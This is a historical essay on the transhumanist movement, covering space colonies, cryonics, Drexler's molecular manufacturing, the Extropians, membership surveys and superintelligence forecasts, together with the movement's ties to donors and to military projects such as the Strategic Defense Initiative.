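# Transhumanists in the 2000s: life extension, nanotechnology, superintelligence, and their links to business and the military

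## What transhumanism was, and how large its organisations were

Transhumanism is the view that people may and should use technology to overcome biological limits such as ageing, disease and limited intelligence. The biologist Julian Huxley proposed the word in a 1957 book. The movement entered the 2000s with a few thousand people, many of them in California, who knew one another mostly through email lists. They expected technology to end ageing, build objects atom by atom and create minds greater than our own. Some of them started organisations, a few of which found rich donors, and some attended the same conferences as defence officials, executives and politicians. Writers explaining today's AI companies often refer to this group, but they disagree about how much it mattered.

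The philosopher Max More wrote the first modern definition of transhumanism in 1990, and the movement's main association, now called Humanity+, still builds on it. Humanity+'s *What is Transhumanism?* defines the term in two parts. The first is a movement whose members hold that people can and should use reason to improve human life fundamentally, above all through technologies that eliminate ageing and enhance the mind and body. The second is the study of what those technologies might do, including their dangers. Some members of the movement spent most of their time worrying about these dangers.

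### The vocabulary

*Life extension* means slowing, stopping or reversing ageing so that people live far longer than they now can. According to Humanity+, transhumanists are interested in it mainly because nobody can yet become "posthuman", but people who survive until better technology arrives may get to use it. "Posthuman" is the movement's word for a being whose abilities go so far beyond ours that we would hesitate to call it human. The official aim was a very long life rather than an endless one. Bostrom (2003), in *The Transhumanist FAQ*, warned that living forever in the strict sense might be impossible even under ideal conditions.

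*Cryonics* is the preservation of a legally dead person at very low temperature in the hope that future medicine can revive them. Robert Ettinger launched the idea in a 1962 book. He reasoned that chemical activity stops in liquid nitrogen, so a body could be stored there until doctors learned to repair both the freezing damage and the original cause of death. Two early cryonics organisations went bankrupt and their patients thawed, which hurt the practice's reputation.

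*Molecular manufacturing* is the engineer Eric Drexler's proposal, published in a 1986 book, for machines that build products by placing atoms or molecules exactly. "Nanotechnology" originally meant this, but the word soon came to cover much ordinary chemistry and materials science as well. By 2005 worldwide funding for nanotechnology research ran to billions of dollars, but little of the work fitted Drexler's vision, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom acknowledged in *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005). A claim from those years that an agency "funded nanotechnology" is therefore almost no evidence that it funded molecular manufacturing.

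A *superintelligence* is a mind much better than the best human minds at almost every intellectual task. The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that designing machines is an intellectual task, so a superintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could then design an even better one. He called the result an "intelligence explosion".

The *Singularity* is a predicted point at which smarter-than-human intelligence makes change too fast or too strange to foresee. The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge gave the idea its best-known form in 1993, when he forecast superhuman intelligence within thirty years. People used the word loosely. James Hughes (2002) wrote in *The Politics of Transhumanism 2.0* that the Extropians, More's libertarian wing of the movement, expected a rupture from some combination of genetics, computing and nanotechnology rather than from any single technology.

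Writers of the period also often used the term *uploading* to mean scanning a brain in enough detail to run the mind as a computer program.

In a passage that must date from soon after 2002, Humanity+ names superintelligence and molecular manufacturing as the two most crucial technologies. The list of central technologies has since changed. Dayna Jeffrey (2025), in *Implications of Transhumanist Future Visions on Present-Day Social and Technological Innovation*, counts as transhumanists those who take seriously radical life extension, posthumanity and AI at or above the human level, but does not include molecular manufacturing.

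### The organisations

Six nonprofits matter most for the years around 2000 to 2005.

| Organisation | Founded | Founders | Purpose | Followers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alcor Life Extension Foundation | 1972 | Fred and Linda Chamberlain | Cryonic preservation | — |
| Foresight Institute | 1986 | Eric Drexler and Christine Peterson | Preparing for molecular manufacturing | — |
| Extropy Institute | 1992 | Max More and T. O. Morrow | Promoting Extropian ideas through conferences and email lists | Thousands of list subscribers (2002) |
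| World Transhumanist Association | 1998 | Nick Bostrom and David Pearce | A common base for transhumanists of all politics | 1,500 (2002); about 3,000 (2005); 4,642 (2007) |
| Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence | 2000 | Eliezer Yudkowsky, with Brian and Sabine Atkins | Building a safe superintelligence | — |
| Methuselah Foundation | Early 2000s | David Gobel and Aubrey de Grey | Research against ageing | — |

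The Extropy Institute and the World Transhumanist Association tried to bring together transhumanists in general, so it makes sense to measure their size by counting followers. Income is a better measure for the other four, which each had a specific purpose and depended on donors or, in Alcor's case, on people who paid for their own preservation.

Even the membership figures slightly overstate the movement's strength. The 1,500 people counted in 2002 were what Hughes called "basic members", who only had to sign up. Most self-described Extropians had never met another one, though small groups gathered in California, Washington and Boston. According to Bostrom, volunteers still ran all of the World Transhumanist Association's activities in 2005. The followings of the association and the Extropy Institute cannot be added together, because the institute was an affiliate of the association and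 More was one of the association's honorary vice-chairs. An estimate of "a few thousand" people is about as precise as the evidence allows.

Early Extropian writing was fiercely libertarian, and critics found the group cultish. Bostrom and Pearce wanted their own group to be more academic and open to the whole political spectrum. Hughes, a sociologist at Trinity College in Connecticut, joined them as secretary in 2001, later became executive director, and ran the membership surveys. Most of what is known about ordinary members comes from him, and he also took part in the movement's arguments about its politics.

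### Who the members were

The association surveyed its members in 2003, 2005 and 2007. Hughes once dated the first survey to 2004, but elsewhere gave 2003. Riccardo Campa, a sociologist who also took part in the movement, reprints the response figures and the answers on religion in *Transumanesimo e religioni* (2026). The political answers come from *Politics of the WTA*, an email Hughes sent to the Extropians' discussion list in 2006. This report combines the email's many small political categories into larger ones.

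| | 2003 | 2005 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 606 | 586 | 760 |
| Response rate | 26% | 36% | 20% |
| Libertarian, all kinds | 23% | 22% | — |
| Left-leaning, US liberal to communist | 35% | 38% | — |
| Not political | 15% | 12% | — |
| Secular | 64% | 62% | 64% |
| Religious or spiritual | 26% | 24% | 31% |

About 90 per cent of respondents were male in both 2003 and 2007, and their average age was between 30 and 33. More than half lived outside the United States, so the movement's reputation as Californian fits some of its leaders and donors better than it fits the association's members.

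Transhumanism's reputation as a libertarian movement is also wrong for this larger association, where a bit over a fifth of respondents were libertarians. The reputation roughly fits the Extropian email list. In a poll of that list in early 2002, which Hughes reports, 56 per cent called themselves libertarian or anarchist, more than 80 per cent were male and more than half were under 30.

Hughes summarised the association's politics differently depending on the argument he was making. In the 2006 email, he answered people who called the association socialist by stressing that even a generous count of left-wingers came to less than 40 per cent. Six years later he used the same surveys to emphasise the left's strength. Hughes (2012), in *The Politics of Transhumanism and the Techno-millennial Imagination, 1626–2030*, wrote that the left outnumbered conservatives and libertarians two to one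 across all three surveys. In the 2003 and 2005 figures, the left was the largest bloc but not a majority, and conservatives were only 2 to 4 per cent. The ratio was about 1.3 to one in 2003 and 1.6 to one in 2005, lower than Hughes claimed.

Respondents' answers on religion were steadier. Nearly two thirds were secular, and atheists were the biggest single group at 30 to 35 per cent. The religious share rose in 2007, but Campa points out that the questionnaire had added options such as "pantheist" and "Mormon", which probably drew in people who had earlier ticked "none of the above". The smallest categories are weak evidence, because one per cent of the 2007 sample is about eight people.

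*The Compatibility of Religious and Transhumanist Views of Metaphysics, Suffering, Virtue* (Hughes 2007) reports that 92 per cent of the association's members surveyed in 2005 thought it would be good if people could become many times more intelligent, and 80 per cent thought the same of living for hundreds of years or longer. Some 78 per cent would consider uploading if it were the only way to go on as a conscious person. Fewer expected a Singularity. In the 2007 survey, almost a third predicted that emerging technologies would bring "abrupt, cataclysmic, worldwide social change by 2040". In *Transhumanists as Nihilists*, Reynolds (2008), a critic of the movement, took "cataclysmic" to mean disastrous and was surprised that people would promote technologies they expected to end so badly. Some respondents may have read the word that way, while others may have meant only "sudden and enormous".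 Expectations of upheaval were more common among the Extropians in 2002. Only 21 per cent expected no event that would radically reshape humanity's future, and the average date given for the next one was 2017.

Respondents to these surveys selected themselves twice, first by joining the association and then by choosing to answer. In December 2007 the association wrote to 4,642 members. Only 3,737 of the addresses still worked, and four in five of those who received the questionnaire did not answer. Someone who thought about uploading every day had more reason to fill it in than someone who had joined on a whim and forgotten, so the results probably describe the keener members. The response rates for the earlier surveys imply that about 2,300 people received the 2003 questionnaire and only about 1,600 received the 2005 one, even though membership was growing. Either the second survey went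 to only part of the membership or someone swapped the two percentages.

Hughes also used the answers to pick ten statements as a test of whether a person is a transhumanist, and reported that 96 per cent of respondents agreed with at least half. The figure is high partly because Hughes chose the statements on which members most agreed.

A membership survey also leaves out people who shared the movement's ideas but never joined, and this larger gap matters more for its links to money and the military. The survey would miss an official who agreed with the whole FAQ, or a donor who funded an entire research programme but belonged to no organisation, though either could matter more than a thousand list subscribers.

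### Four kinds of overlap

Finding those people requires checking each connection separately, and "connected to" can mean at least four different things. The examples here are invented.

*Shared people* means that the same person is involved in both transhumanism and business or the military. For example, an engineer might design guidance systems for a missile company and sit on the board of a cryonics society. The link is real, but it may involve only the engineer. The company may not know about the engineer's role in the society, and the society may have no interest in missiles.

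Transhumanists and people from the military attended some of the same meetings. For example, a colonel might give a talk on future soldiers at a nanotechnology conference where half the audience had signed up to be frozen after death.

*Shared money* means that one side pays the other. A defence agency gives a transhumanist nonprofit $200,000 to study drugs that improve memory.

*Shared ideas* are goals that both sides hold, whether or not they ever met. For example, an air force report and a transhumanist newsletter both recommend research into doing without sleep. One author may have read the other, but it is just as possible that they reached the idea separately, because the air force has tired pilots and the newsletter's editor wants more time awake.

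A speaker list is poor evidence of an alliance, though people often cite it as proof. Organisers invite critics, celebrities and people who happen to be in town, and speakers come to recruit, to argue, to collect a fee or out of curiosity. Neither side has any obligation to the other after the talk. A payment is stronger evidence because someone with authority over a budget chose it over other uses of the money, and the decision usually leaves a record with an amount, a date and a stated purpose.

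We can weigh either kind of evidence by how much more often we would see it if the two sides were working together than if they were not. Suppose that nine in ten organisations that work with the military have had an officer speak at a conference, and that six in ten similar organisations that don't work with it have too. Learning of a talk then multiplies the odds of a working relationship by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5. Suppose also that half of the organisations that work with the military have received money from it, compared with one in fifty of the others, perhaps for renting out a hall. Learning of a payment then multiplies the odds by 0.5/0.02, or 25. A talk at a closed planning session would deserve more weight than one at a public conference. These numbers are made up, but we should expect this sort of difference between payments and public talks.

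Payments can also mislead as evidence of support for transhumanism. An agency that paid a nonprofit for a study of memory drugs was buying only the study, and its officials may think cryonics is absurd. The nonprofit may still have spent the overhead from that contract on its newsletter.

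## 1974 to 1989: how space colonies, molecular machines and cryonics came together

In March 1972 the Club of Rome, an association of businessmen, politicians and scientists, published *The Limits to Growth*. Based on computer simulations of the world economy, the report warned that industrial growth could not continue at its current pace. Economists and scientists criticised the method, but the report started a fierce debate about whether governments would have to hold their economies steady, regulate population and perhaps restrict personal freedom to avoid running out of resources.

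Some people rejected the limits entirely. In *California Dreamin'*, the historian W. Patrick McCray follows a group of them from space colonies to nanotechnology and life extension. He calls the leading figures "visioneers", from "visionary" and "engineer". They did detailed engineering studies of things nobody could yet build, then sought money and publicity. The causes became connected largely because several of these people moved from one to the next and brought their friends and mailing lists with them.

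### Space colonies and the L5 Society

In 1969 Gerard O'Neill, a physicist at Princeton University, asked a group of students whether the surface of a planet was the right place for a growing technological civilisation. He came to think it was not, because lifting people and materials off even a small planet like Mars takes a lot of energy, and it would be easier to build settlements in open space. He designed huge rotating habitats that would orbit between the Earth and the Moon. Settlers would use electromagnetic catapults called mass drivers to throw building materials from the Moon into space, and would sell solar power to Earth. O'Neill put the cost of the first colony at about $30 billion, compared with about $25 billion for NASA's Apollo programme. McCray points out that the estimate relied on several optimistic assumptions, including NASA's own cost projections.

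The idea reached the public in May 1974, when O'Neill held a small conference at Princeton and the *New York Times* put it on the front page. The seed money came from a foundation started by Stewart Brand, a counterculture publisher in the San Francisco Bay Area. O'Neill then wrote an article for *Physics Today*, and in the summer of 1975 Stanford University and NASA's Ames Research Center hosted a longer study of how people could live in space permanently.

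Keith and Carolyn Henson, who ran a small technology firm in Tucson, Arizona, read the article and founded the L5 Society in August 1975. They named it after a point in space where gravitational forces balance, so a colony there would keep a stable orbit. The society's stated goal was to disband at a mass meeting in a space colony.

Historians disagree about how big the society became. Michaud (1986), in *Reaching for the High Frontier*, a history of the space movement that draws on interviews with its members, gives 126 members in November 1975, about 3,000 in 1978 and about 9,500 in 1984. McCray says it never had more than about 5,000. The society lived almost entirely on dues, and Michaud puts its 1984 budget at about a third of a million dollars, which is roughly $35 each for 9,500 members or $67 each for 5,000. The lower amount seems more likely for club dues in 1984, so Michaud's membership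 figure is probably closer for that year.

L5 members resembled the transhumanists James Hughes surveyed twenty years later. Michaud's chapter *The New Demographics of Space* reports a 1983 survey in which 86 per cent of L5 members were male, 61 per cent were single and 71 per cent had degrees. About half were between 25 and 35. Computing was the most common line of work, at 18 per cent, and other surveys found an unusually high share of libertarians. Members cheered when Congressman George Brown told the society's 1984 conference that they were "5 percent Democrat, 5 percent Republican, and 90 percent anarchist".

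L5 also attracted Timothy Leary, the psychologist best known for promoting LSD. After leaving prison in 1976, following a term for drug offences, Leary toured the country with a new slogan, SMI²LE, which stood for space migration, intelligence increase and life extension. He supported the L5 Society and brought in some of its early members. In Berkeley, a small group called the Network formed around the slogan and described its interests as starflight, immortality research and higher intelligence. O'Neill, who wanted engineers and congressmen to take space colonies seriously, kept away from Leary, and soon from the Hensons too.

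Leary's slogan is close to what transhumanists hoped for in 2000, except that it had space migration where they had molecular manufacturing. But it was only a list of goals, with no explanation of how progress towards one would bring the others nearer.

The society began lobbying in 1977, when its members campaigned to save funding for a Jupiter probe. Its biggest political fight came in 1979, against the Moon treaty, a draft United Nations agreement that the society's leaders thought would discourage private mining in space. They hired a Washington lobbyist, Leigh Ratiner, and sent volunteers to brief congressional staff. Two of the most active volunteers were Eric Drexler, an engineer from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and Christine Peterson, the future founders of the Foresight Institute. The State Department shelved the treaty, and L5 celebrated its first major political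 victory. Thomas Heppenheimer, a former L5 activist, called the society "the tail on a very large dog". Michaud also gives it much less credit than it gave itself, because Congress mainly disliked the treaty's resemblance to proposed rules on seabed mining, which mattered to American companies.

### The Citizens' Advisory Council and missile defence

After Ronald Reagan won the presidency in November 1980, the science fiction writer Jerry Pournelle, an L5 board member, organised a group to advise the new administration. It met from 30 January to 1 February 1981 at the home of Pournelle's co-author Larry Niven, according to The Space Review's *Forces of darkness and light*, and named itself the Citizens' Advisory Council on National Space Policy. The L5 Society and the American Astronautical Society, a professional body, sponsored the meeting.

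About thirty people came. *Space, The Crucial Frontier*, a report for L5's members (Gluckman, 1981), lists space activists and novelists alongside George Merrick, a vice-president at North American Aerospace Operations, and Gordon Woodcock, who managed a space station study at Boeing. Lowell Wood came from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, where he worked on advanced weapons. John McCarthy, the computer scientist who had coined the term "artificial intelligence", also came.

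The participants spent a weekend writing a joint document, which is better evidence of cooperation than a shared conference platform would be. They asked for a permanent crewed base in orbit by 1990, the ability to set up a lunar base by 2000 and $30 million a year for research on solar power from space. They also rejected the Club of Rome's report, *The Limits to Growth*, writing that "we do not have to accept limits to growth". In Gluckman's account, the recommendations were about space, not longer lives or greater intelligence. The meeting therefore connects the defence industry to people who later promoted nanotechnology and cryonics, but not yet to those causes.

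The council's report also had a section on beam weapons, which neither account in the society's magazine mentioned. According to Michaud, the report predicted that a major war in the near future would probably end in a "quite bloodless triumph" for whichever country owned the space lasers.

L5 members had been arguing about such weapons for five years. In May 1976 Keith Henson wrote in the society's magazine that a solar power satellite could also drive a laser for shooting down missiles. He raised the subject reluctantly, and a reader soon objected that most members would not want it. By 1979 Henson had become an enthusiast and was proposing "space forts" made from asteroids. He reasoned that the military could afford to pay for mining in space, and that once the mines existed, most of the work of building colonies would be done. In 1983 he wrote that going into space on the back of the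 military "may not be very dignified ...". Carolyn Henson, who had protested against the Vietnam war, also came to support space-based defence after talking to two laser weapons experts.

The sociologist William Sims Bainbridge had argued in 1976 that German rocket enthusiasts took a "military detour" when they built the V-2 for Hitler, and that spaceflight would probably have failed without it. Many L5 members found the idea of a second military detour repellent, because they wanted to go into space partly to leave wars behind.

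In 1981 Daniel Graham, a retired general who had directed the Defense Intelligence Agency and advised Reagan's campaign, started High Frontier, a project to promote missile defence. It shared its name with O'Neill's book on space colonies, *The High Frontier*. Graham's team worked with the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, and, according to Reason's *Battlestar America*, several dozen aerospace executives. In March 1982 the team proposed a first layer of 432 satellites that would destroy missiles by hitting them. Pournelle says that he wrote the preface to their report, that another L5 activist contributed to its economics, and that Graham hired some of his staff from the society. Newt Gingrich, then a Georgia congressman, was among the politicians who backed space-based defence. By early 1984 High Frontier had about 40,000 subscribers. The Progressive Space Forum, a Californian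 group that supported space settlement but opposed space weapons, had 250 members by Michaud's count.

In March 1983, Reagan announced what became the Strategic Defense Initiative, a research programme on stopping nuclear missiles. Members of the council later claimed much of the credit. Pournelle said Reagan's national security adviser had passed on their report, and the novelist Robert Heinlein said it led directly to Reagan's speech. The historian Peter Westwick, whose research The Space Review summarises, found no evidence from the time that the council had any direct role in the decision. He instead points to advances in sensors and microelectronics, worries about the vulnerability of American missiles, and public pressure over nuclear weapons. He does think space enthusiasts helped prepare public opinion.

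The dates support Westwick. Maxwell Hunter, an engineer at Lockheed, began thinking about space-based missile defence in 1967. He briefed the air force, the army and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk military research, and by 1971 he had a contract to study the idea. Henson's article appeared five years later. The L5 Society could have given Graham staff, mailing lists and enthusiasm, but defence officials already had the idea.

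The argument peaked at L5's conference in San Francisco in April 1984, where Pournelle and Keith Henson wanted the society to endorse missile defence. Observers had predicted that the more left-wing members would leave if it did. The board decided not to take a position. Within a year L5 was discussing a merger with the more conventional National Space Institute, and Michaud names falling membership in both organisations as an important reason. It is hard to tell whether the quarrel over weapons caused any of L5's losses, because the National Space Institute was also shrinking and had argued about weapons much less.

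### From solar sails to molecular machines

Drexler was one of the society's most active board members through these years. He had been thinking about large-scale industry in space as a student at MIT, before O'Neill published anything, and a professor there put the two in touch. Drexler commented on a draft of O'Neill's 1974 article, helped plan the Princeton conference and became O'Neill's first research assistant on space colonies. He also worked on a prototype mass driver.

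*A Future without Limits*, the Distillations review of McCray's later book, traces Drexler's interest in very small things to solar sails, sheets of metal film so thin that sunlight can push them through space. Making such films led Drexler to think about new ways of manufacturing. In a broadly compatible account, McCray adds the influence of the new field of protein engineering and of Richard Feynman, the physicist who had talked in 1959 about building machines at nearly the scale of atoms.

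Drexler published the idea in 1981 in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. He began from the fact that living cells already contain molecular machines. A ribosome, for example, follows genetic instructions to string together amino acids in order, much as a 1950s machine tool cut metal according to a punched tape. The chain then folds into a protein, whose shape determines what it can do. If engineers could design proteins, they could build devices that cells do not make.

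The obstacle was that nobody could reliably predict how a protein chain would fold, even though genetic engineers in the 1980s could make bacteria produce almost any chain they liked. In *Engines of Creation*, his 1986 book for general readers, Drexler replied that predicting the folding of natural proteins and designing new ones are different problems. He argued that natural proteins had not evolved to fold in ways scientists find easy to understand, but an engineer could use only chains that fold predictably.

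Protein machines are soft and mostly need water, so Drexler proposed using them to build tougher machines, perhaps as hard as diamond. The protein machines would hold reactive molecules in exactly the right position, so that chemical bonds would form only where the designer wanted them. He called the tougher machines "assemblers" and thought they could make almost any chemically stable structure, including more assemblers. He estimated that a single assembler could multiply into a one-ton mass of them in about a day. Other scientists later rejected much of this, but in the mid-1980s few had considered it.

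### How the machines would revive the frozen

Freezing damages cells badly, and supporters of cryonics could only say that medicine had advanced quickly and would presumably learn to repair the damage one day. Drexler gave them a mechanism for the repair, and his 1981 paper mentioned that a future ability to repair freezing damage had consequences for preserving biological material today. In April 1984, two years before his book came out, Alcor's magazine *Cryonics* named molecular engineering as one way patients might be revived.

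In *Molecular Technology and Cell Repair Machines*, a talk at a life extension festival at Lake Tahoe, Drexler (1985) argued that disease, ageing and freezing damage all consist of molecules that are broken or in the wrong place. Assemblers could build devices small enough to enter a cell, recognise a molecule that should not be there, cut it out and restore the original structure. The devices would need computers, and the main question was whether enough computing power would fit inside a cell.

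Drexler estimated how small a computer could be by imagining a mechanical one that sends signals by pushing and pulling rods made from single chains of carbon atoms. The rods would be about three ångströms across. The wires on chips of a few years earlier were about three microns across, or 10,000 times wider. Shrinking a device by that factor in all three dimensions reduces its volume by a factor of a trillion. The processor of an Apple Macintosh would then take up less than a thousandth of a cubic micron. About a thousand of them would fill the volume of a bacterium, and about a million would fill the volume of a human cell. A repair machine would need only a small part of that.

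Drexler thought patients who could not wait for such machines could be suspended now. Reversible suspended animation requires stopping the body's processes and later restarting them, but only the stopping has to work at present. In the book's chapter "A Door to the Future", he therefore tells readers to judge present methods "in light of the ultimate abilities of future medicine". On this view, it is no objection that today's doctors cannot revive anyone from liquid nitrogen.

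A machine repairing freezing damage can put a molecule back only if something shows where it belonged. Any healthy liver cell could show the general layout of a damaged one. Memories are harder to restore because they presumably depend on the detailed connections in one person's brain, and no other brain contains a copy. If ice scrambles those connections beyond reconstruction, even perfect machines could produce a healthy person without memories.

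Even if the structure survives, the organisation must keep the body cold for decades, someone must build the machines, and someone must then choose to use them on people who died long ago. A person who gave each of these four conditions, including the structure's survival, an even chance and treated them as independent would put the chance of revival at one in sixteen. Drexler's work mainly affected the prospects for building the machines. But one in sixteen is still better than the chance of revival after burial, so the argument could persuade people who thought cryonics would probably fail.

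Drexler told the Lake Tahoe audience that people resisted when told directly that they might escape death, because humans had adapted over thousands of years to death being inescapable. Nanotechnology, he said, offered "an indirect approach, for selling the idea of cryonics". People would come for the computers, the spacecraft and the economics, and then find that long life followed from ideas they had already accepted. He said he presented the ideas in this order when he spoke to space audiences.

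Cryonicists and Silicon Valley programmers were among the first to take up nanotechnology, and Alcor's membership tripled between 1987 and 1990. McCray thinks their enthusiasm did not help Drexler's reputation among academic researchers. Calvin Quate, a Stanford engineering professor, told a reporter in 1991 that Drexler was "too far out" for people to take seriously.

### How artificial intelligence would speed the work

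Drexler expected computers to do much of the designing. In the 1985 talk he argued that automated engineering would shorten the time it takes to develop any new technology, including molecular machines. He thought the speed-up would probably begin in twenty years, give or take ten. He based this partly on two government programmes, Japan's Fifth Generation project and DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative, which was spending almost a billion dollars on machine intelligence.

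Molecular machines would also help AI. The AI researcher Marvin Minsky, who later supervised Drexler's doctorate at MIT, wrote in the foreword to *Engines of Creation* that engineers might assemble trillions of molecular devices into intelligent machines. Better design software would speed the development of assemblers, which would then build better computers to run the software. This loop resembles I. J. Good's intelligence explosion, but includes a manufacturing step.

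By 1986 the three hopes had an argument connecting them, which Leary's slogan had lacked. Molecular machines would repair bodies, AI would design the machines, and people who died too early could wait in liquid nitrogen. The chapters of *Engines of Creation* run from thinking machines through space, healing and long life to cryonics and the limits to growth. A reader interested in one of these subjects would also find the others, along with a chapter on how the same machines could destroy the world.

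The talk also shows some contact with the military. Drexler mentioned a workshop on molecular electronics sponsored by the US Naval Research Laboratory, and said he had given a paper at the next one in the series. He also said that self-copying machines could be a nastier form of germ warfare. The navy's researchers wanted smaller circuits, while Drexler thought the same methods would lead to assemblers, and his remarks don't show that the navy paid him.

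### Who paid for the Foresight Institute

Drexler and Peterson, by then married, moved from Massachusetts to Silicon Valley in 1985 and founded the Foresight Institute in Palo Alto the following year. They recruited first from the space movement. James Bennett, a rocket entrepreneur who helped set up the institute, told McCray that the founders treated L5 as "a mine for lessons learned" and wanted something less like a mass movement. With fewer members, the institute would need bigger donors, and there were such donors in Silicon Valley.

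John Walker, a founder of the software company Autodesk, read *Engines of Creation* and became a supporter. His interest was at least partly commercial, since Autodesk made programs for designing buildings and machine parts, and he reasoned that nobody could design objects atom by atom without similar software. Mitch Kapor, a founder of the software company Lotus, was another early donor. McCray doesn't report how much either man gave or why Kapor donated.

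The more typical donor was a programmer whose employer had gone public. Bennett remembered such people ending up with "two or three million" dollars and giving Foresight a few thousand, or one or two dollars in every thousand they had. A gift this small shows that a person found the subject interesting, and perhaps hoped it was true, but not that they had staked much on it.

Many of the connections were made through Xanadu, a pre-Web software project in Palo Alto to build a worldwide network of linked documents. Drexler advised the project and Walker supported it. A 1990 feature on cryonics in a San Jose newspaper profiled several Xanadu people among its "nerds on ice".

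Stewart Brand, whose foundation had helped pay for O'Neill's first conference, joined Foresight's board and praised Drexler in a bestselling 1987 book. That year Brand and the futurist Peter Schwartz helped start the Global Business Network, a San Francisco consultancy that advised companies about the future. The network gave Foresight advice and introductions to business leaders for its first big nanotechnology conference, held at Stanford in October 1989. Apple and Sun Microsystems were among the sponsors of Foresight's conferences over the years.

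Apple's sponsorship is good evidence that Foresight had become respectable in Silicon Valley by then. By the reasoning in section one, it counts for more than a speech because it is a payment. It is still poor evidence that anyone at Apple wanted to live for ever, since a company may sponsor a conference mainly to get its name in front of the engineers who attend.

### Was it California?

McCray argues that California "attracted and nurtured" such people, though he doesn't claim that they could have flourished only there. He attributes this to electronics, biotechnology and aerospace companies being close together, research centres that tolerated speculative engineering, rich donors, and local politics that mixed the counterculture with free markets.

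California had about a tenth of the American population but, by McCray's count, about a third of the space groups that had formed by 1980. This may reflect government spending more than culture, since the state received 37.6 per cent of NASA's main contracts in 1983, slightly more than its share of the groups. Of the 26 people whom cryonicists were keeping frozen in the United States in 1990, 24 were in California, but that count partly reflects where the storage tanks were.

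Hugh Millward's study of L5's membership in 1979 offers a better test, because it compared states across the country. He found that membership was densest in the West and Southwest, with pockets in New England and the Midwest. The best predictor of a state's membership rate was its proportion of college students, followed by income per person and then the presence of a NASA centre or major contractor. Whether or not it had hippies, a rich, well-educated state with an aerospace industry should therefore have produced a good number of members.

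McCray also chose cases with ties to California, so the state appears in all of them. But the ideas came from several places. O'Neill taught at Princeton, the Hensons started L5 in Arizona, and Drexler worked out molecular manufacturing in Massachusetts.

McCray's case is much stronger for money and introductions. Even the Princeton conference of 1974 got its seed money from the Bay Area. Drexler had published his central idea four years before he moved west, but he finished the book, founded the institute and found his donors after he arrived.

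## 1988 to 1999: why the Extropians treated the three technologies as one project

In 1988 two graduate students in Los Angeles, Max More and T. O. Morrow, printed 50 copies of a magazine called *Extropy*. Hughes reports that More had helped pioneer cryonics in England before he moved to the University of Southern California to study philosophy. Morrow coined the title as an opposite to entropy, a measure of disorder in physics. Goertzel's *The Extropian Creed* lists life extension, machine intelligence, space exploration and uploading among the first issue's topics. An email list followed in 1991 and a conference in 1994, where Drexler spoke and the roboticist Hans Moravec argued that robots would inevitably replace us.

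Most of the arguing happened on the Extropians' mailing list. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* describes an archive of about 130,000 messages from 2,000 people over roughly eight years, or about 45 a day. The Observer (1995) described Extropian T-shirts, a special handshake and the greeting "Upward and Outward!", and the Ottawa Citizen (1995) listed Ayn Rand, Friedrich Hayek, comic books, cryonics and nanotechnology among the ingredients of the philosophy. Members thought the three technologies belonged together, and by the late 1990s some of them could explain why, although the newspaper descriptions make the technologies look like a random collection of enthusiasms.

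### The argument as members made it

In *The Extropian Principles*, More (1996) called for "an unlimited lifespan" in the first of five principles, alongside greater intelligence and expansion into the universe. He supported research on ageing, "interim measures like biostasis" (cryonics) and eventually uploading. He also listed technologies that would speed up the transformation, including genetic engineering, artificial intelligence, virtual reality and migration off the planet. More grouped these by their shared purpose of removing natural limits. He didn't argue that any of them depended on another, and he mentioned the Singularity only as something expected "in the eyes of some of us".

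Other members' tighter argument was that a person alive in the 1990s should first try to live long enough to reach better medicine, with cryonics as a backup. Molecular machines would then repair the body cell by cell, as Drexler had described, and a superintelligence would invent those machines much sooner than people could. *No nanotech before AI*, a July 2000 post to the list, gave only a few known ways to become immortal: using nanotechnology to stay in good shape, uploading ourselves, or developing an AI that worked out how to do one or the other.

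Vernor Vinge largely supplied the reasons for expecting so much from a superintelligence. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) compared its arrival to the appearance of human beings. Animals usually adapt only as fast as natural selection allows, but humans can solve many problems thousands of times faster by asking "what if" in their heads. Vinge argued that a mind that ran such simulations even faster would cause a similar jump, and could then help create its own successor. He concluded that developments people had thought a million years away would probably come in the next century.

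Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. He also described what to expect if he was wrong. Some researchers suspected that a single neuron did far more computing than most people assumed, in which case the computers of the time might be ten orders of magnitude short of a brain. Hardware improvements would then level off in the early 2000s, because nobody could automate the increasingly complicated design work, and nothing would ever "wake up". NASA's Lewis Research Center co-sponsored the symposium where Vinge presented the essay, but we can infer little from that about what NASA thought of it.

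In *Predictions from Philosophy?*, Bostrom (1997) argued that a superintelligence could tell us how to build molecular machines, and that these machines could produce a superintelligence by copying the structure of the best human brains in faster materials. He admitted in a note that this was very oversimplified, since a mind running a million times faster would find the outside world a million times slower. But if the link held even roughly, whichever technology came first would soon lead to the other. He listed reviving people in cryonic suspension among the possible results.

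Marvin Minsky, who had written the foreword to Drexler's book, observed in *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?* that our health often gives out before we become wise or wealthy. People who wanted better minds would therefore want longer lives too, and he expected them eventually to use nanotechnology to replace their brains entirely.

### Where the dates came from

The argument matters to a living person only if the technologies arrive soon enough. Members usually estimated when they would arrive by comparing computers with brains. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, multiplied 100 billion neurons by 5,000 connections each, 100 signals a second and 5 bits a signal, and got roughly 10¹⁷ operations a second. Moravec had reached a lower figure, 10¹⁴, by estimating the computing needed to do the retina's job and scaling up to the whole brain. The fastest supercomputer at the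 end of 1997 performed 1.5 × 10¹² operations a second. If speeds doubled every 12 to 18 months, supercomputers would reach Moravec's figure between 2004 and 2008 and Bostrom's between 2015 and 2024.

Someone would also have to write the software. Bostrom thought researchers could imitate the brain's learning methods once neuroscientists understood them, and his "wild guess" was that this would take about fifteen years. In a 2005 postscript he noted that an IBM machine had passed Moravec's figure, but nobody seemed to have made a dramatic breakthrough in general AI. In 1997 he had put the chance of superintelligence within forty years at more than 50 per cent. By 2008 he put the chance of superintelligence by 2033 at less than 50 per cent. The two estimates are just about compatible, though he had probably become less confident.

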